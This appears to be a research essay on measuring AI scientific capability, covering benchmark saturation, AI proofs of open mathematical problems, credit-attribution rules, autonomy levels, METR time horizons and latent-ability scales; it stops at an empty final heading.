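# Building a scale of AI scientific capability: citations, researcher productivity and expert ratings as anchors

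## What a scale of scientific capability must do that a benchmark score does not

A scale of AI scientific capability rates AI systems by the research results they can produce, such as new theorems, algorithms or treatments. Forecasters need one to state how much science AI will do by a given date, and to check afterwards whether they were right. Until recently they could use benchmarks instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions whose answers the test's makers already know, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly. These scores are easy to produce and compare, and they worked well as long as the best systems failed most of the questions.

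### Saturated tests and open problems

When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert reasoning across many disciplines, the best system scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. FrontierMath is a set of 338 original mathematics problems, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical one takes a researcher in the right branch several hours. Models had reached 94% on it by September 2026, as Benjamin Todd notes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), so later models can gain at most six points.

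In the same year, AI systems settled questions that had no answer key. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős expected this number to grow barely faster than n. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many n, in which the number of pairs is at least n to a fixed power greater than 1, and Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that this power can be 1.014. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the model's result the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

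A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture followed on 6 October. The conjecture implies that, for a range of optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof was one of 372 results OpenAI released that day. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. The positions of those zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Six OpenAI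 papers dated 4 December disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by exhibiting a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

### What a percentage leaves out

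Two models that each attempt 50 open problems and solve three will both score 6%, even if one solves the three easiest and the other's three include a problem that has occupied its field for forty years.

OpenAI's October release is close to a real example of this. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to its model, so 372 results make a rate of 9.3%. It describes at least three of the results as "Fields Medal level", after the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Without those three, the rate falls to 9.2%. The catalogue in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the Unique Games Conjecture as one of forty numbered entries under theoretical computer science, in the same way as a somewhat faster algorithm for the Subset Sum problem. FrontierMath also weights correct answers equally by design, giving one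 point for each and none for anything else.

The rate also depends on which problems are chosen. Leech and colleagues compare the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A different list of problems is a more likely explanation for the gap than a decline in the company's mathematical ability. In the sciences, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives results from 2025 in which the best models beat human chemists' average score on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, while frontier models scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, where the task is to reproduce published astrophysics papers. A combined score for the two tests could fall almost anywhere between those results, depending on how many questions each test contributed.

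The definition of success matters just as much. According to Leech and colleagues' account of OpenAI's own figures, 63% of the 372 October results are full solutions and another 27% cover special cases. Counting only full solutions lowers the rate to about 6%. The same ambiguity arose earlier, in 2025, when Terence Tao and three other mathematicians ran AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the system improved on the best known solution in 23 cases and equalled it in 36. Its success rate was 34%, or 88% if ties count.

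### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens supplied the usual terms for types of scale in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which classifies scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing what they represent. On an ordinal scale, only the order carries information, so one can relabel the values in any way that preserves it. On an interval scale, the differences also carry information, so one can only move the zero and change the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale has a true zero, so one can change only the unit, as in converting metres to feet.

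A statement has meaning on a given scale if it stays true under every change the scale allows. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the readings are 68 and 50. But the step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C on both scales.

| Scale | What the numbers carry | Everyday example | Statement about AI that it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Hardness of minerals | "This system is better than last year's" |
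| Interval | Order and differences | Temperature in Celsius | "It improved as much this year as last year" |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Length | "It is twice as capable" |

A benchmark score is a ratio scale for the number of test questions a system answered correctly, but at best an ordinal scale for ability. If one system improves from 8% to 54% and another from 94% to 97%, the first gains 46 points and the second gains 3, but both halve their error rates. The test provides no basis for choosing between these measures, so a claim that progress has sped up or slowed down may reflect only which one was used.

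Averages have the same problem. Suppose judges grade results from 1 to 4, and one system has produced a 1 and a 4 while another has produced two 3s. The second system has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the grades are only ordinal, the top grade could just as well be 10, and the first system would then lead by 5.5 to 3. This matters for scientific results because people disagree about how far apart a good paper and a historic one are.

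Forecasters can still answer many questions with a scale that only ranks results. For example, judges need only recognise the top grade to settle whether an AI system has produced a top-grade result before 2029. Questions about the pace of progress need at least an interval scale, and claims that capability has doubled need a ratio scale with a defensible zero.

### Reliability, validity and anchors

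Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. Even a test with an answer key can be unreliable. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Research problems are harder to mark. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions. OpenAI reversed its judgement of one of its own attempts, a change of ten percentage points on a ten-problem test, and then thought at least five were likely to be correct. For some problems, its staff had picked the best of several attempts by hand.

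Validity is how far a measure reflects what it is meant to measure, and a measure can be perfectly reliable without being valid. The Riemann hypothesis provides an example. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros proven to lie on the critical line, where the hypothesis places all of them, from 41.6% to 67.2%. The figure is exact and anyone can check it, but even 100% would not settle the hypothesis, because a share of infinitely many zeros can reach 100% and still leave exceptions. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* accordingly judged the problem no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. The full proof came about three months later, and tracking the percentage would have given no good way to predict it.

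In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Many of the benchmarks' makers had only vaguely defined the ability they meant to measure, and only 16% had used a statistical test to compare models. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argued that validity is a property of the claim drawn from a score, more than of the test. A high mark on a mathematics exam is good evidence that a model can pass mathematics exams, but the claim that it can reason in general, or do research, needs separate evidence. On this view, 94% on FrontierMath is a sound result, but forecasters of scientific discovery are tempted to infer too much from it.

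An anchor is an outside reference that gives a point on a scale its meaning, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius. Human performance is the most common anchor for AI tests. The best AI agent scored 38.8% on PaperArena, a test of end-to-end research tasks, but that score is hard to interpret without the PhD experts' score of 83.5%, reported by Stanford HAI. For discoveries, there are three obvious candidates: how often other researchers cite a result, how a human scientist with comparable output would rank among other scientists, and how significant experts judge the result to be. Significance here means how much a result matters to its field, regardless of how hard it was to obtain or how little human help the AI had.

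All three have to cope with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large values make up much of the total. Wealth is distributed this way, but adult height is not, since adding the tallest person alive to a crowd barely changes the average. By most measures, scientific output is also heavy-tailed. If a few results carry most of the value, a scale that can't distinguish among the top results misses the differences that matter most.

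### What a forecaster needs

A scale used for forecasting should have no ceiling, keep the same meaning over the years, allow comparison across fields, have a known measurement error, and produce a value by the date the question resolves. Benchmarks do well at producing a value on time and tolerably on known error, which is much of their appeal.

A list of famous unsolved problems, the obvious substitute for a benchmark, also has a ceiling. Each problem can be resolved only once, and several of the best were resolved in the autumn of 2026. It is also very hard to forecast when a given problem will be resolved. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists, the writer recalls being asked in 2006 and expecting a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011, then being asked again in 2016 and expecting one by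 2026. In January 2026 the same writer expected to wait another ten to twenty years.

Keeping the meaning of a score stable is difficult because benchmarks change and human judgement may drift. FrontierMath scores from before and after June 2026 refer to different sets of problems under nearly the same name. The unit distance result stood out in May, but by October hundreds of results had arrived on a single day. A judge who first saw the same proof then might well have graded it lower, though its place in geometry had not changed. Comparing fields is also difficult, since a theorem and a drug target have no natural unit in common and the drug target needs laboratory confirmation. Stanford HAI described the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as still short at the end of 2025, which a scale built on mathematics alone would not show.

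Some of the error comes from ordinary sampling. On a test of 300 problems, a score of 94% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so two successors at 96% and 97% would be practically indistinguishable. New results can also contain errors. Within four days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. Any count taken on the first day was slightly wrong, so a forecast question should state when the count takes place.

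The deadline is the hardest requirement to reconcile with the rest. Correctness can now be established very quickly. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof one day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Understanding takes longer. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of its proofs had yet been understood by any human.

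The order can also be reversed. One of the two proofs of the Poincaré result follows a programme that Morrison had helped to develop years before (Morrison 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*), so specialists could see at once why it mattered, although the Lean proof covers only the other route. For the unit distance result, the mathematician Thomas Bloom proposed judging importance by asking "has this taught us something new about the problem?" Bloom answered with a moderated yes, and expected number theorists to spend the following months looking at what else the method could do. If a question resolves in a fixed year, its resolution can reflect only the part of that answer known by then.

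## Deciding what counts as a contribution and who made it

A forecast question about AI discoveries has to define what it counts. A workable definition of a contribution is a result that is new to public knowledge, has been checked, and can be credited to a human, an AI or both. Each part of this definition is hard to apply in practice, and the unit of counting is also hard to choose. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, so counting papers gives almost twice the total of counting problems.

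### Capability, output and the speed of a field

People use "AI progress in science" for three quantities. Capability is what a model can do under fixed conditions, such as a set list of problems, a set budget and no human help. Output is what people have produced with models, using whatever money, patience and expertise they had. The speed of a field is how much faster it moves than it would have without AI.

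Measures of an AI system's output and of its capability can differ widely. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, none of which had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. A month later, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 3% of 68 open Erdős problems on a budget of $300 per problem. The first figure measures output and the second measures capability. They don't conflict, because the problems, the budgets and probably the number of attempts were different.

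Neither figure measures how fast the field is advancing. A model can solve a problem that nobody was working on, which adds one result to total output but may not advance the field. A model that saves every number theorist two hours a day could speed up number theory without being credited with any theorems.

Someone deciding how closely to guard a new model needs a forecast of its capability. The number of open problems AI will have solved by 2028 is a measure of output, so forecasting it also requires predicting how much companies will spend and which successes they will publish. Forecasts of when a disease will become treatable depend on the speed of a field, which requires estimating what researchers would have found without AI.

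### What an announced result leaves out

Most of the public evidence is about output, though people often read it as evidence of capability. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) objects that most of this evidence does not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom sort his objections into four shortcomings: reporting bias, undisclosed costs, unclear human guidance, and contamination by earlier literature. They add a fifth, the lack of any comparison across models.

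Reporting bias arises when companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. Suppose a company announces five solutions and spends $2,000 on each attempt. If it tried ten problems, its model solves half of such problems, at $4,000 per solution. If it tried 1,000, the model solves 0.5% of them, at $400,000 per solution. Luck cannot account for this difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 81% in the first case and from about 0.2% to 1.2% in the second. If the company tries another 200 similar problems next year, a forecaster should expect about 100 solutions in the first case and about one in the second.

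The five solutions would still show that such results are possible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the best AI results to date as an "existence proof" in this sense. To learn how common such results are, one needs the full set of problems attempted, including the failures.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that drafts, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. In December 2025, Aletheia attempted the 700 problems that a website of Erdős's problems then listed as open. It returned 212 candidate answers, and mathematicians could reach a definite verdict on 200. They judged 63 technically correct, but 50 of these relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often one that made it trivial. Of the other 13, five identified solutions already in the literature,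 four rediscovered published solutions, and four were new in whole or in part. The success rate is 31.5% if it counts technically correct answers among those graded, or 0.6% if it counts new solutions among the problems attempted. The experts thought that none of the four new solutions amounted to a research paper on its own.

Repeated attempts also raise the number of problems counted as solved. On the ten problems in First Proof's first challenge, one run of Aletheia got four right and another got five. Taking the better answer to each problem gives six correct answers.

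Costs are often hard to determine even when a company states them. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took OpenAI to mean that it spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten August problems, and noted that there was no information on how many other problems had cost as much without being solved. The OpenAI passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* could also mean that $2,000 covered all ten.

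Human guidance is even harder to quantify. Anthropic wrote that Claude reached its August result on the zeta function "after some encouraging prompts". Telling a model to keep going contributes much less than naming the right lemma, and only the transcript shows which happened.

Contamination ranges from reproducing a published proof to recombining known techniques, which mathematicians often do and regard as research. Two Erdős problems are clear cases. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, and problem 1089 is answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have noticed. Feng and colleagues therefore treat their own count of new results as an upper bound. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found that only 9 of 24 systems reported any method for verifying novelty.

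The fifth shortcoming affected the first AI solution to a problem on Epoch AI's list of open problems. Two people obtained the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could also solve the problem at least some of the time. A reader who saw only the original announcement might have concluded that GPT-5.4 Pro was ahead of the other models.

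Controlled testing removes every shortcoming except contamination. Adamczewski and Bloom fix the problems in advance, give each model the same budget and allow no human help. They address contamination by using only unsolved problems, though they concede that a solution may still contain little that is new. A drawback is that models must write their proofs in Lean, so a model that finds a correct argument but fails to formalise it scores zero.

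### Autonomy as a separate axis

A model may produce a proof from a one-line prompt, or it may produce the same proof only after a mathematician has guided it for several weeks. The theorem matters equally to its field either way, but the second route takes weeks of a mathematician's time for each theorem, which limits how many more will follow. If a single score rewarded both significance and autonomy, readers could not tell from a rise in the score which had improved.

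Ross King, who helped build a robot scientist called Adam that ran its own experiments on yeast genes, proposes six levels of autonomy. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, defines them by how much humans intervene:

| Level | What the system does | What humans do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: None | Carries out only the calculations or searches they request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
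| 1: Task | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: Closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4: Research programme | Forms its own subsidiary questions and pursues them to conclusions in a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
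| 5: Open-ended | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

King asks researchers to report autonomy separately from significance, capability, generality, scale, reliability and risk. On this view, a system at level 3 autonomy can discover something important, and one at level 5 can produce trivial or wrong results. For example, OpenAI chose the problems for its October 2026 mathematics release, so the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture was working on a question humans had chosen. That is arguably only level 3 on King's descriptions, although few results in the field are more important.

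Feng and colleagues apply the same principle to mathematics with a grid. One axis has three levels of autonomy: primarily human, human-AI collaboration, and essentially autonomous. The other has five levels of significance, and they placed their own results as follows:

| Significance | Primarily human | Collaboration | Essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Negligible novelty | | | Three Erdős problems |
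| 1: Minor novelty | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2: Publishable | Two papers | Two papers | One paper |
| 3: Major advance | | | |
| 4: Landmark breakthrough | | | |

Level 2 is deliberately wide and covers the great majority of papers by professional mathematicians. Level 3 corresponds to papers in the five leading general journals, and Level 4 to results on the scale of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In March 2026 the team knew of no autonomous result close to Level 3. The unit distance result followed in May. Adamczewski and Bloom count it among three AI solutions to famous Erdős problems that they consider, taken together, a watershed.

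Feng and colleagues also published "interaction cards" for their main papers, which list who asked for what and who supplied it. The card for the autonomous paper records three human queries, each followed by a complete solution. In one of the collaborative papers, Aletheia outlined the proof and supplied the crucial ideas, and two mathematicians worked out the details. A reader who disagrees with a label can use the card to assign a different one.

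The autonomy label does not show how often the systems succeed. The autonomous paper came from a wider test of research problems, and the systems made no progress on most of them unaided.

Forecasters also need to name the framework they are using, because level 4 can mean different things. In *AutoResearch AI* (2026), level 4 is the top level, at which AI carries out research from end to end without needing humans for routine work. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics, level 4 means independent work towards goals that humans have set, and only level 5 includes choosing the goals. The ZGCM-1 team rated AI's autonomy in the team's own research and development at level 2 to level 4, depending on the task, and concluded that a single level for the whole workflow would be misleading.

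### Epoch AI's attribution rules

In practice, someone has to decide who gets the credit. Epoch AI faced this decision in August 2026 with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a list of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer program can check. It had given each problem a notability tier in advance and put the one about the Mathieu group M23 in the second-highest tier. *Inverse Galois*, Epoch AI's page on the problem, estimated that an expert would need three to twelve months.

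The problem concerns the symmetries of polynomials. The Galois group of a polynomial consists of the ways to rearrange its roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them with rational coefficients. Mathematicians want to know whether every finite group is the Galois group of some polynomial with rational coefficients. M23 was the only one of the 26 exceptional finite simple groups, called sporadic groups, that nobody had obtained from such a polynomial.

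Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, established the result in the title with a polynomial of degree 23. The standard method is to find three classes of elements in the group that determine exactly one geometric object of a certain kind, because an object that is unique in this way has equations with rational coefficients. For M23, no choice of three classes gives exactly one. The team used the choice that gives the fewest, seven, and computed the corresponding curves numerically. They then recovered the exact numbers from the decimals and verified the result algebraically. One of the seven curves is algebraically distinct from the other six, and it yields the polynomial. If all seven had been algebraically interchangeable, as one might expect, none would have had rational equations.

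The core idea could be the decision to examine a case where the standard method fails, or it could be part of the computation. On 11 August Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. To credit AI, it required that AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and it relied heavily on what the authors said. One author had said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning, and another had said that humans clearly made some of the most important decisions.

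The next day Epoch AI credited the Hadamard matrix of order 668 to AI. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and 668 was the smallest order for which mathematicians expected one to exist but had not found it. A researcher at Anthropic reported the solution and credited three humans and Claude. Epoch AI called its decision provisional and promised to revise it if further reports showed that humans had contributed significantly to the core mathematical ideas. Outsiders had little information about the method, and the researcher Nechita could offer only a "rough guess": new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing power and good search software.

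On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. It had seen several solutions that humans had actively directed but would probably not have reached without AI. For analyses that need a simple split between humans and AI, it suggested counting these as AI solutions, whereas its earlier policy had counted them as human.

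The change can move the count even if nobody solves anything new. The table applies both rules to these two problems under three accounts of what happened:

| Account of the two solutions | Credited to AI, August rule | Credited to AI, September rule with a simple split |
|---|---|---|
| M23 mainly human, Hadamard autonomous | 1 | 1 |
| M23 joint, Hadamard autonomous | 1 | 2 |
| Both joint | 0 | 2 |

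Epoch AI updated several problems in September, but its change log does not list them, so it is unclear from the log whether M23 now has the joint label. As of 27 November, the log showed no revision of the Hadamard decision.

Decisions about notability can also change the total. The March solution, the benchmark's first from an AI, was to a problem about hypergraphs. Epoch AI removed that problem on 31 July, having decided in hindsight that it was not notable enough, so a count of AI solutions on the current list would leave out the March one.

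A forecaster also can't determine AI's contribution from the author list. Humans wrote the final versions of all the Aletheia papers, even the one whose mathematics came entirely from AI, because the team held that only humans can take responsibility for a paper. Incentives also distort descriptions of AI's role. Feng and colleagues observe that AI's proponents gain from exaggerating what it can do, and that mathematicians can attract more attention by overstating its part in their own work. A forecast question is safer if it includes separate counts of autonomous solutions and solutions in which AI was instrumental, and quotes the rule for each as it stood on a given date.

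### Verification and digestion

A contribution also has to be correct, and a computer check can only partly establish this. The check confirms that a proof proves a particular formal statement, but that statement may differ from the problem people cared about. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system tried to prove or disprove 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

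Tao argues that even a correct proof of the right statement is unfinished if nobody understands it. The essay starts from the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and adds a requirement each time the goal proves inadequate. Pursuing only the first goal would produce many wrong proofs, so someone must verify them. Experts may be unable to follow a verified proof, so someone must explain it clearly. Other mathematicians must then absorb the result into their own work, and eventually it should enter the textbooks in its most natural form. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable. Tao also thinks authors should not publish a result if they cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if they have a formal proof.

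Proofs establish that theorems are true, and they also give readers techniques to use on other problems. Tao points out that human authors take extra care over hard steps, which helps readers see where to slow down, whereas AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the new idea. If models produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, people may not understand more mathematics even as the number of proven theorems grows.

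One can object that a theorem is useful before anyone understands its proof, because mathematicians and other AI systems can build on a verified statement. A scale that counted only results humans had understood would also partly measure how much time experts had to spare, so a model's score could stagnate because experts were too busy to study its proofs. Tao's essay assumes that AI will soon be able to do much research-level mathematics and considers what mathematicians should then value. Tao does not offer the argument as a measure of capability.

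For forecasting, the two views are compatible if each contribution is recorded with several dates. For a question about capability or output, a result can count once someone has verified the proof and confirmed that it answers the intended problem. For a question about the speed of the field, it should count only after other researchers have understood it and begun to use it. Understanding also comes in degrees. Huang and colleagues set out their M23 proof step by step but write that they have no conceptual explanation for why one of the seven curves stands apart.

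## Scales that already have a unit: task length and latent ability

A forecaster would not need a new scale if an existing one already tracked scientific capability. Two existing measures cover models from several years, and their scores can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one estimate of a model's underlying, or latent, ability.

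### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on a set of tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

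METR then runs each model several times on every task and records whether it passed. Finally, it fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. METR (2026) gives the formula as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses that level.

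The formula is easier to use in terms of the odds of success, which are (h/t) to the power β. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and β is 1. Its odds are 4 to 1 (80%) on a two-hour task and 1 to 2 (33%) on a 16-hour task.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a great deal. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR times people who have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours.

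### Extrapolating the trend

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in twelve months (3.3 doublings), so the longest would be roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks, in November 2027. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the inputs.

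| Change to the calculation | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|
| None | 270 hours |
| Doubling time 10% shorter | 350 hours |
| Doubling time 10% longer | 220 hours |
| Doubling time of 7 months, as before 2024 | 90 hours |
| True starting point half as high | 140 hours |
| True starting point twice as high | 540 hours |

The doubling time is a more reliable input than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

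METR gives similar warnings. It estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Its human completion times are also noisy, and the longest are probably overestimates because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This inflates the horizons of the best models. A handful of tasks can also change a horizon substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite and just over 7 hours without the public tasks. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its suite at the time.

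Changing the task suite can make a forecast wrong even if the trend holds. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March this looked much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), because Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66). Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February gives about 68 hours in November. The reported figure was 27 hours, close to Cotra's original forecast. Perhaps the February figure was too high, or perhaps the new tasks are harder than earlier tasks of the same length. When METR (2026) moved to an earlier revised suite in January, the horizons of individual models changed by between −57% and +55%.

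The extrapolation also assumes that 270-hour tasks relate to 27-hour tasks in the same way that 27-hour tasks relate to shorter ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, see no prior reason to expect this. Checking the assumption by timing two people on each of fifty 270-hour tasks would take 27,000 hours, or more than thirteen years of full-time work.

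### Estimating ability from test results

Item response theory is a family of statistical methods, familiar from educational testing, for estimating how able test-takers are and how hard questions are from the same set of answers. In its simplest form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. Statisticians can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so they estimate both by finding the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers.

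METR's curve has the same form, with β log h as the ability and β log t as the difficulty. METR bases the difficulty on how long people take to complete each task, whereas the usual approach infers it from the test-takers' results.

Tests that share questions can be placed on one scale. Suppose an old model took an old test, a new model took a new one, and the tests share some questions, all equally hard. The old model answers 50% of the shared questions correctly and the new model 73%, so the new model is one unit more able. If the new model gets 27% on the rest of the new test, those questions are one unit above its ability and two above the old model's. We would expect the old model to score about 12% on them, although it was never tested on them.

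Models scored on several tests can link those tests in the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assigns a difficulty and a slope to each benchmark rather than to each question. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the same method with different units, and Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154 on it.

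The link depends on how much the data overlap. Anthropic's version of the index adds many internal benchmarks. According to third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because so few results connect the internal and public data.

### Why the scale has no natural zero

The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of them, so the data can't determine where zero is. Ho and colleagues put it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. On their scale GPT-5's score is 1.66 times GPT-4's, but if the zero were ten units lower it would be only 1.09 times GPT-4's, so these ratios are meaningless. Comparing differences is safer, because o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 wherever the zero is.

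Such a scale is therefore at best an interval scale, and only if the logistic curve is the right one. A scale with its upper part stretched, and a curve changed to match, would fit the same answers equally well. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability is a true interval scale, because a small change in score can reflect a large change in what a system can do.

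Time has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model's horizon is ten times another's. But this doesn't mean that the model is ten times as capable, or that every tenfold increase is an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the models' results and compared it with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They also found that their estimates of latent ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizon estimates do. METR's chart may therefore track latent ability more closely than time.

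This matters for claims that progress has sped up. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes a further acceleration, of uncertain cause, on Anthropic's index. Outsiders can check little of the second finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on. Accelerations are hard to detect even on an interval scale. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time.

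In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers pretraining loss, a measure that needs no test questions. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. It has a unit, information per word fragment, and a true zero, which a model would reach by predicting every fragment with certainty. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. It is incomplete as a scale of scientific capability because models learn to solve science problems during reinforcement learning, and the loss does not measure that learning.

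### Applying the scales to open problems

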